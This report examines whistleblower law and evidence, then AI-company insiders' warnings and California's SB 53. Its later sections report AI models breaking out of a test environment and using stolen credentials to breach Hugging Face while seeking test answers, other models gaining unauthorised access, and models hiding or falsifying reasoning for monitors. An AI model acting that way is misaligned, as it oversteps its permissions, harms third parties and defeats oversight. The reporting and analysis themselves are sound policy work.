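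The stricter standard reduced these problems, but it would also discourage some safety warnings, because people like the battery engineer might not meet it. The reasonable belief standard in many statutes is a compromise between the stricter and looser standards. The experiment gives good reason to enforce the requirement that a belief be reasonable, and to give investigators enough staff to dismiss bad claims quickly.

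### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all 216 reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17 per cent, more than any other group, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 per cent and financial analysts 13.8 per cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices such fraud, exposed 6.6 per cent.

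Employees' lead in exposing fraud is modest, given how much more they know than outsiders. The researchers tested whether money would bring more of them forward by comparing health care, where qui tam suits offer a reward, with other industries. Employees exposed about 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent elsewhere.

The gap is large enough to suggest that rewards matter, but they are not the only difference between health care and other industries. For example, many ordinary staff handle false bills, while a few executives can falsify a company's accounts. The study also counted only discovered frauds, so we don't know how many others employees in other industries knew about and kept quiet.

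Nguyen and Perez (2018) tested a smaller change in incentives. Some US states have their own false claims laws, which give people more reason to sue over fraud against Medicaid, but the number of qui tam suits did not increase as those incentives rose. This does not contradict the comparison between industries, because every whistleblower in the study could already seek a reward under federal law. The result suggests that having a reward at all may matter more than making it somewhat bigger.

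Rewards may also save money by stopping frauds that would have continued. The economist Jetson Leder-Luis examined four kinds of fraud against Medicare, using its payments from 1999 to 2016 and government records of whistleblowers' suits filed over three decades. Medicare saved about ten times what the settlements recovered, according to whistleblower.law's *New Economic Study*, a law firm's summary of the research. The estimate is some of the best evidence that qui tam suits deter fraud, which the settlements with drug companies did not establish. However, it covers only four kinds of fraud, and weaker suits may save much less.

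### How the SEC pays for information

The SEC has run its own reward programme since Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. A whistleblower sends the agency a tip and does not have to sue anyone. If original information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects. The money comes from a fund financed by penalties on offenders, so the rewards do not reduce what the agency returns to investors.

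The percentage depends on how useful the information was and how much the person helped. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), whistleblowers who did nothing wrong normally get the full 30 per cent if the award would not exceed $5 million. On a $10 million penalty, that means $3 million. The agency pays less to people who delayed reporting without good reason or took part in the misconduct. In fiscal 2025, it cut eight awards for delay and four for involvement.

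Very few tips lead to a payment. Arnold & Porter's *Top Takeaways From the Annual Report on the SEC's Whistleblower Program* (2024) put the number of tips at 12,322 in fiscal 2022, 18,354 in 2023 and 24,980 in 2024. It predicted that the number had probably peaked, but the number rose again the following year.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All tips | 24,980 | about 27,000 |
| Tips from the same two people | over 14,000 | about 12,000 |
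| Tips from everyone else | under 11,000 | about 15,000 |
| People who received awards | 47 | 48 |
| Total awarded | over $255 million | over $60 million |

Two people sent more than half of the tips in 2024, according to the SEC, and most awards are for information from earlier years, so it would be wrong to conclude that a tip has a one in 500 chance of earning money. Among people whose claims reached a final decision in fiscal 2025, 48 received an award and 275 did not, so about one in seven succeeded. Many other tips never led to a case in which anyone could make a claim.

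The annual total depends heavily on a few large cases. Outten Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program 2024 Results* (2025) lists a single award of $98 million, more than a third of the amount awarded that year. A whistleblower can also win an award and receive nothing if the SEC has not yet collected any of the penalty, as happened in 2025.

This model is hard to apply to many safety warnings because the rewards come out of penalties. If the battery company has broken no rule, there is no penalty to share. The engineer might qualify for a reward if the company had hidden the fires from its shareholders, but the case would then be about misleading investors, and the SEC could not order a recall.

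### Do rewards attract false reports or replace moral motives?

Critics say rewards tempt people to invent or exaggerate wrongdoing. The SEC certainly receives a lot of useless material, and two people alone sent it over 26,000 tips in two years. Sorting through it all may delay the SEC's response to an important warning. But a false tip earns nothing unless it leads to a successful case, and the SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards. It barred five people in fiscal 2025.

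Research on qui tam suits gives this objection little support. In the 2007 version of their study, Dyck and colleagues reported that rewards helped expose fraud without increasing frivolous suits. Nguyen and Perez found that the quality of suits did not change as states strengthened their incentives, but the number of suits did not rise either, so this is only a weak test. A qui tam suit also needs a lawyer, who usually gets paid only if the suit succeeds and will turn away hopeless cases. A tip to the SEC costs almost nothing to send, so the evidence about lawsuits is less relevant to tips.

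Another worry is that rewards might deter employees who would have reported out of conscience but fear seeming greedy. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2018), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, tested this in an experiment that varied both the reward and whether participants expected other people to judge them. Rewards made participants more likely to report and did little to weaken the effect of wanting social approval. Public judgement encouraged reporting when people could see the harm the wrongdoing caused, but discouraged it when the harm was less obvious.

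Wallmeier and Promann describe broad experimental evidence that money makes people more willing to report. However, laboratory participants risk only a few dollars and some discomfort, whereas DeNoble and Galatis risked their careers. The experimental results are at least consistent with real cases. Beri and Baker found a financial motive in 27 per cent of their 30 cases, although few of those whistleblowers could have expected a reward. Moral motives were far more common, as they were among the pharmaceutical whistleblowers who spoke to Kesselheim's team.

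Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, a review of law and research in the United States and Europe, conclude that in economic theory rewards strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but can have unwelcome side effects. Company executives often say that rewards will lead staff to take problems straight to the government, leaving the company no chance to fix them. The legal scholar Iwasaki calls this the "discouragement effect" and argues that it lacks empirical support, according to Whistleblower Network News' *International criticism of whistleblower rewards shown to be unsubstantiated*. The site campaigns for rewards, but the pharmaceutical cases support Iwasaki, since most of those insiders had complained internally first. The SEC can also raise an award for someone who used the company's own channels, which weakens the incentive to bypass them.

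### When internal hotlines help

An internal hotline can reach a problem sooner than a regulator can, and using one is easier for an employee who is loyal to the company, but its effect depends on what happens after the call. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes an experiment in which misconduct spread quickly among participants when there was no reporting system or nobody used it. The paper also reports that when punishment was severe and certain, people were willing to report and the system reduced misconduct substantially.

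According to the paper, a company that promises zero tolerance but does not enforce it may make matters worse. Staff learn that fraud is safe when they see a colleague report it and the culprit keep his job. The paper's experiment was about cheating for money and cannot show how an engineering company should run a hotline, but its result fits Millstone, where Galatis's internal notice of violation did not stop the fuel moves.

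Retaliation laws and hotlines can conflict. Unless employees know that the law protects internal reports, their safest course is to say nothing to the company and go straight to an agency. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to a supervisor, which is why Murray could bring a claim.

### Rule 21F-17 and the cost of writing a gag clause

Most legal limits on confidentiality agreements work as a defence. If a company sues an employee for talking to a regulator, the employee can tell the court that the clause is void. The company loses the case but pays no penalty for having written the clause, which may still keep other employees quiet.

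SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. Sayidali and colleagues stress that imposing a silencing agreement breaks the rule even if it never silences anyone. The SEC can therefore act on the text of a contract without finding an employee who wanted to speak but was too frightened, which would be almost impossible.

The risk of a fine can give a company a reason to remove a gag clause. Suppose a clause that courts will not enforce still discourages one troublesome report every few years. If the law only makes the clause void, including it costs the company nothing. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the SEC will notice it and impose a $2 million penalty, the clause has an expected cost of $100,000. A careful lawyer will then probably delete it or add a sentence saying that staff may contact the SEC, so that an employee who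 later reads the contract will find no threat in it.

In fiscal 2024 the SEC brought 11 cases against companies and individuals for obstructing whistleblowers, some of them over restrictive agreements. According to the SEC, that was more than in any earlier year and over twice as many as in 2023. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million, the largest penalty so far for this kind of offence. Its agreements restricted customers who had received payments from the firm, not employees, which shows how broadly the rule against obstructing whistleblowers applies.

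No published study has measured whether the rule increases reporting, and its deterrent effect depends on the SEC continuing to enforce it. The SEC's 2025 report describes awards, denials and frivolous claims but mentions no cases about silencing agreements, though the agency may still have brought some. Companies watch an agency's priorities and may stop revising their contracts if penalties become rare.

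The rule also covers only communication with the SEC, so a clause could comply with it and still forbid an engineer from warning customers, a journalist or a safety regulator. An insider's protection therefore depends on which agency is responsible for the danger.

### What changes an insider's decision to speak

Suppose the battery engineer earns $150,000 a year, puts the chance of being fired for reporting at one in four, and expects to need two years to find a similar job. The expected loss from reporting is $75,000. If a ban on retaliation gives fired employees a one in five chance of full compensation, the expected loss falls to $60,000. One in five is close to the share of Sarbanes-Oxley cases that end in a win or a settlement, but this estimate of the ban's benefit is generous because many settlements pay less than the full loss.

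If the ban instead made the company's managers careful enough to halve the chance of dismissal, the expected loss would fall to $37,500 even if no dismissed employee recovered anything. A retaliation ban therefore helps someone who has not yet spoken up mostly by preventing dismissal. Insiders who hear mainly about people like Murray may not believe that it prevents many dismissals, and may see it chiefly as a remedy for harm that has already happened.

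A reward affects an insider's decision to speak out only if the insider knows about it and the company has probably broken a law that carries a large penalty. A 1 per cent chance of a $2 million award is worth $20,000 to the engineer, which is less than the engineer can expect to lose by speaking out, even with a ban on retaliation. This may be why insiders who are motivated by money usually have a moral motive too.

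A rule against imposing gag clauses also helps before anyone speaks, because it keeps the threat out of the contract a worried employee reads. A law that only makes the clause void helps mainly after the company has sued, unless the employee already knows about the law or can afford a lawyer to explain it. Neither kind of law changes the belief that a report will achieve nothing, and cases like Galatis's give insiders some reason to believe that.

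## What have people leaving AI companies warned of, and what followed?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used to impose an unusually heavy penalty on departing staff who refused to sign its gag clause. It paid employees partly in equity, a claim on its future profits that they earned in stages and that could be worth millions of dollars. When they left, they received an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign, they could lose all the equity they had already earned.

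### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed these terms on 17 May 2024, days after both leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety team had resigned. Her second article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, describes how the company pressed people to sign. In two cases it gave them seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one man did find a lawyer, the company stopped saying it could cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it. Since OpenAI arranged the sales, someone shut out of them might never turn the equity into money.

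A company that relies on an ordinary confidentiality agreement has to sue to enforce it, and may lose. But OpenAI was threatening to withhold equity it already controlled. A one in ten chance of losing $2 million in equity has an expected cost of $200,000, ten times the expected cost of the lawsuit the battery engineer feared.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked in OpenAI's governance division, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He had nearly $2 million at stake, which he said was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He told Piper that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI responsibly, according to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

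Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the day after Piper's first article. Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then found his signature on company documents that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. He may not have read them closely, but he could no longer treat the clause as a clerical mistake. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel anyone's equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms.

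Altman also said that staff had been fixing the exit paperwork for about a month, which would mean they started around the time Kokotajlo refused to sign. But OpenAI released people who had already signed only after Vox published the terms. A commenter in *OpenAI Fallout* doubted that everyone had been released, and pointed out that anyone still bound by the agreement could not say so. Piper later said she was confident that OpenAI had released most people.

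### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, one of whom had previously been at Anthropic, another frontier AI company. Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill, and four of those six still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal activity, whereas no law yet covered many of the dangers that worried them. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

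1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. Give current and former staff an anonymous way to report risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
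4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request was the hardest for a company to accept because, unlike the first three, it could expose the company's secrets once an employee decided that the other channels had failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories had revealed very little, though it acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why. Kokotajlo's one specific charge was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model, in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The New York Times later reported that Microsoft had changed its account, saying that a small test of Bing in India had used an early version of the model without approval from the safety board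 it shared with OpenAI.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI insiders had complained to the SEC about the company's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to waive their right to a whistleblower reward, required them to get the company's consent before giving information to the government, and banned disparagement without an exception for reports to the SEC. If they were right, the agreements probably broke the SEC's Rule 21F-17. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

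OpenAI had already dropped the worst terms when the complaint arrived, but the complaint gave Congress grounds to question the company. Senator Charles Grassley, who had watched how the FDA treated David Graham, wrote to Altman in August asking for details of the agreements. In October OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns. By then Anthropic had acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained non-disparagement clauses, and said that former staff were free to raise safety concerns.

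William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the letter, gave a Senate subcommittee a more specific warning that September, one that did not depend on predictions about the future of AI. He testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

### Departures in 2025 and early 2026

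In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to accept a brief opposing the company's plan to end its founding nonprofit's control of the business. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly told staff that this control was essential to the company's mission. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The former employees could describe what leaders had promised inside the company, but the attorneys general had power over the plan, and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was already suing to stop it.

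OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led its product policy team, in early January 2026. According to The Wall Street Journal, she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic text. She had told colleagues that it could harm some users and that the company could not reliably keep it from teenagers. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false", and the timing alone does not show which account is right.

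Two researchers resigned publicly the following month. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and wrote in The New York Times that people's intimate conversations with a chatbot would give advertisers a new way to manipulate them. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI and several other crises. He said he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but gave no example that a regulator could investigate.

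### The July break-in and the staff petition

The most alarming facts of 2026 came from AI companies themselves, not from departing insiders. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion by itself and told the police, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

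On 28 July, employees of several frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development, particularly if AI systems began designing their own successors faster than people could follow. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Company leaders also supported the petition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories (267 of 1,134) were anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The total passed 1,300 by September. Because people who disagreed had no way to register that,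 the petition is not a survey of the industry and gives only a minimum for the number who were concerned.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood it but had persuaded themselves that they had to build superintelligence first because no rival would be as responsible.

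Coxon's post reached more than 100 million people overnight, but it contained little that a regulator could act on. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead but expected that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had worked there for only four months. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), he disagreed with Anthropic's leaders in particular over whether the United States and China could negotiate an end to the race.

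Unlike Wigand's employer, Anthropic did not try to discredit the man who had left. Two of its employees publicly agreed with him the same week. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and said he was speaking for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei had also been warning that AI could become frightening within months.

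CNN reported on 16 September that dozens of people in the industry had supported Coxon. Some spoke under their own names, including Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic and said he would give up his equity for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. Others stayed anonymous, including a researcher who had recently left a leading company. The researcher told CNN that staff had reason to use their bargaining power now, because they would lose it as AI took over their work.

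### Anonymous warnings about unreleased models

The next major report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), appeared in November and relied entirely on unnamed people for its account of events inside the companies. More than two dozen sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. They also said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote out a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

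More than two dozen people are harder to dismiss than one, but readers cannot tell how many of them had seen the tests. Mills describes them as familiar with the internal debates, but some of the people who discussed whether to keep training worked outside the two companies. She also does not say how many had left.

Neither company denied the account. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. One remedy under discussion was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only their results. Anthropic's remark about internal models applies to that proposal, which would make outsiders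 depend even more on insiders.

### Which warnings can anyone check?

A regulator can check whether three of 200 batteries caught fire, as the battery engineer said, but it can't check in the same way whether the company will one day cause a disaster. Most AI insiders have made both kinds of claim, in very different proportions.

| Who spoke | Position at the time | Specific facts | Judgements about the future |
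|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Had resigned | Exit terms, the test of Bing in India | OpenAI will not handle AGI responsibly |
| Saunders, 2024 | Had resigned | Security gaps that would have let engineers steal models | AGI could arrive within a few years |
| Beiermeister, 2026 | Employed when she objected, later dismissed | Weak controls on teenagers' access | Adult mode will harm some users |
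| Coxon, 2026 | Resigning | Models recognise when someone is testing them | The race could end in human extinction |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Still employed | No plan yet for aligning a superintelligence | A chance of extinction above 10 per cent within a decade |
| Mills's sources, November 2026 | Anonymous, inside and outside the companies | Models escape control in tests and disguise their reasoning | Executives will put profit before safety |

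Most of the facts Coxon gave were already public, because Anthropic had published evidence that its models recognise when they are being tested. Outsiders learned more from Hubinger's admission, because it came from the person in charge of the work. Mills's anonymous sources made what may be the most serious claims in the table. Outsiders cannot check those claims without the test records, but an official with the power to demand the records could confirm or refute them.

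### What the warnings changed

OpenAI's exit agreements are still the clearest case of a warning changing what an AI company did, and nothing in the 2026 record is as easy to trace. Former employees supplied the documents, a reporter published them, and the company dropped the terms within days.

Both companies paused some of their work after the July break-ins, and Nolan attributes this partly to mounting concern among staff. But *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the companies announced pauses in some evaluations when they disclosed the incidents, so the incidents are enough to explain the pauses. By mid-September, Altman and Musk had agreed to Amodei's proposal to place independent watchdogs inside AI companies. Coxon's post may have made it awkward to refuse, but only the timing links the post to their agreement,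 and the idea came from an executive. The same is true of the release requirements that OpenAI's spokesperson cited in November.

In 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and more than 100 other current and former AI company employees supported a California safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener, but the governor vetoed it that September. Wiener introduced a narrower bill in February 2025, which at first mainly protected AI whistleblowers and set out a plan for public computing power. It became law that September with further duties for companies. The insiders probably influenced its emphasis on whistleblowers, which closely matches their complaints from 2024. But the expert report that the governor had requested also recommended such protection, and Wiener had begun trying to regulate frontier AI before Vox's reporting.

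In Congress, the link between a warning and a bill is clearest in Grassley's case. He asked OpenAI about its agreements in August 2024 and introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers the following May. This timing is good evidence that the disclosures prompted the bill, though Grassley had championed whistleblowers in other industries for decades. Congress has not passed the bill.

Coxon's effect is less certain. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which he did before the end of September. Congress has not passed that bill either. Sanders had been calling for limits on AI since at least 2025, and the break-ins had given him a strong argument in July. He announced the bill within a day of the post, so it was very likely already in preparation.

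The official inquiries that followed came from the Senate in 2024. Senator Grassley based his questions directly on the complaint to the SEC, and senators called Saunders as a witness because he had spoken out. The SEC investigates in private, so the complaint's effect there is unknown.

### Reasons to doubt the warnings

People who work on a model learn what it does now, but a forecast of human extinction depends on systems nobody has built. An AI security specialist at Carnegie Mellon University told CBS News, in *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real"*, that the danger of AI escaping control was real but that the direst warnings were misplaced. No evidence could currently support some of Coxon's claims, such as that going more slowly could reduce the risk to zero.

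The insiders are also not independent of one another. When people asked Coxon how a disaster might unfold, he directed them to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write. The researcher who had recently left a company told CNN that anyone who spent more than a few hours in that community would find that many people were worried. If 50 engineers reach the same view after reading the same essays and going to the same parties, their agreement is weaker evidence than 50 separate judgements.

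Surveys reach a little beyond the frontier companies. In 2022 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied, about 17 per cent of those contacted. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10 per cent when the question specified that this would happen through people losing control of advanced AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first and cannot be more likely, so the wording must have affected the answers substantially. Many researchers outside the frontier companies do take the danger seriously, but their figures, like Hubinger's, are not measurements.

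Self-interest is harder to assess because staff have several different interests at stake. They own equity that rises in value if investors believe their product is enormously powerful, and in September both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Rules that bind every company would let each one be careful without losing ground to its rivals. Slower progress would also protect the bargaining power that staff expect to lose. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity vested, which is good evidence that he was not trying to raise that company's value, though he still owns equity in OpenAI.

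Some critics on the left call such alarm "criti-hype", meaning criticism that advertises a technology by exaggerating its power. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) answers that the dangers can be real even if companies exaggerate. On the right, Thorne's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) described the September alarm as an orchestrated launch. Orchestration would not make Coxon wrong, just as the planning behind the 1976 resignations did not make reactors safe.

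The charge that these warnings are promotion fits some much better than others. An executive who says his company's product may soon be dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it will be powerful. The companies endorsed the July petition, so it is weak evidence that staff were telling the public something their employers wanted to hide. Nobody at OpenAI stood to gain when former employees revealed the exit agreements or described how easily an engineer could have stolen GPT-4.

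## What legal protection does an AI company's employee have now?

When former OpenAI employees revealed the company's exit agreements in 2024, no US legislature had passed a law for people in their position. Several states have since done so, but an employee's protection still depends on where they work, what their job is and whether the company has broken a law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that state law matters so much because federal statutes protect private-sector whistleblowers only if they work in particular industries or report particular offences, and because most people who work on frontier models are in California.

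A researcher might test her company's new model and find that, with some coaxing, it can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. The company has run every test it promised and has said nothing false about the results. It plans to release the model with safeguards that she thinks many users could get around. She believes people will die, but as far as she can tell, the company has broken no law.

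### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. An employer may not punish them for reporting a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The section also offers some protection against blacklisting, because an employer may not punish someone for having made such a report in a former job.

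The section would not help the researcher, because she has no violation to report. It would not help the battery engineer either. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies this gap as one of the law's two main weaknesses. The other is that the law excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour.

SB 53, Senator Wiener's second bill, took effect in January 2026 and created many more violations that employees could report. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. They must not make materially false statements about such risks, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell a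 suitable authority within 24 hours.

Any employee in California can report a breach of these duties under section 1102.5. If the company's framework promised an outside test for chemical weapons risks and managers skipped it to meet a launch date, the researcher could report that, and so could an accountant who noticed that no invoice for the test had arrived. But each company writes its own framework, and the law lists the topics it must cover without setting a minimum standard of safety. A company that promises little is therefore harder to catch breaking its promises.

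The duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties, including the framework, apply only if the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Companies do not always publish how much computing power they use, so an employee on the training team may know better than any outside lawyer whether the company is covered. On 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to meet the computing threshold, and only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both. Three days later, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, described OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and others as subject to Californian and European rules.

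### The catastrophic risk test

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger when the company has broken no law. The researcher would have to satisfy all of these conditions:

1. Her job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
2. She has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.
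3. The danger comes from a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property.
4. In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, would commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or would evade its developer's or user's control.

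She probably meets all four, since her job is testing models and a nerve agent is a chemical weapon. A colleague who builds the chatbot's shopping feature and sees the same results probably does not. Nobody yet knows where the courts will draw the line. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading of "covered employee" could include everyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model is one kind of critical safety incident. A narrow reading might cover only part of the safety team.

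The requirement about the number of likely victims is just as hard to apply. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the release will lead to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths, and her report might qualify because the possible attack is far above the threshold and the law sets no minimum probability. A flaw certain to kill 40 people and hurt nobody else would not qualify, even though its expected toll is four times as high. Few employees could make these calculations with any confidence, and the institute worries that the uncertainty will keep them quiet.

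The test excludes some serious dangers no matter how many people they threaten. The institute gives the example of a model that provides excellent advice on making conventional explosives for a terrorist attack. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count either, nor do hundreds of deaths that aren't part of a single incident. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so it doesn't protect an employee who fears what the armed forces might lawfully do with a model.

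The warnings of the past three years would have fared very differently under this test. Beiermeister's concern about teenagers and erotic text falls well short. Coxon's forecast of a race to extinction involves a large enough harm, but he would have struggled to show that the danger was specific. Saunders described security gaps that would have let engineers steal OpenAI's models, but theft by a person is not one of the listed routes to catastrophe. He might have done better to report a violation, because a large company must now describe in its framework how it protects unreleased models, and it must follow that framework.

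### Who may hear the warning in California

Under SB 53, an employee can report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate. The attorney general already runs a whistleblower hotline that covered employees may use. The law does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the term includes members of Congress, to whom Saunders gave his evidence. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, is not on the list, but employees can report a violation to it under section 1102.5.

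It is unclear what the attorney general would do with the researcher's report. The office can pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after considering trade secrets and security. From January 2027 it must also publish an anonymised yearly summary of such reports. But the institute found that the office has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The researcher could therefore be protected when reporting to an office that has no power to stop the release. At Millstone, by contrast, Galatis faced a regulator that had the power to act but did not see that it needed to.

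The researcher might also face a trade secrets claim. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Her test results may well be a trade secret, and she suspects no violation. SB 53 forbids her employer to punish her for the report but does not mention immunity from a trade secrets claim. A careful lawyer would probably look for a possible breach of the framework before the researcher sent anything.

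### What a Californian employee can win

SB 53 uses the same burden of proof as the laws that protect nuclear workers and people who report securities fraud. The company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated the employee the same way without the report. Another California law, SB 497, presumes retaliation if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by two groups that campaign for stronger protection.

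The most valuable part of SB 53 may be how quickly it lets an employee get help. An employee can ask a court for a temporary order once there is reasonable cause to believe the company has retaliated, and the judge must consider whether the punishment would discourage colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force while the company appeals. Unlike Murray at UBS, a dismissed researcher could in principle be back at work within weeks, though the company could still dismiss her for an unrelated reason.

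The fine for retaliation is small. California can impose up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, while other breaches of SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for a large developer, earns $10,000 in about ten minutes. The employee's own lawsuit is a more serious threat, because the company may have to pay damages and SB 53 allows a court to make it pay a successful employee's legal fees.

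### New York's older and broader law

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains no protection for whistleblowers. It otherwise closely follows SB 53, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting critical safety incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026.

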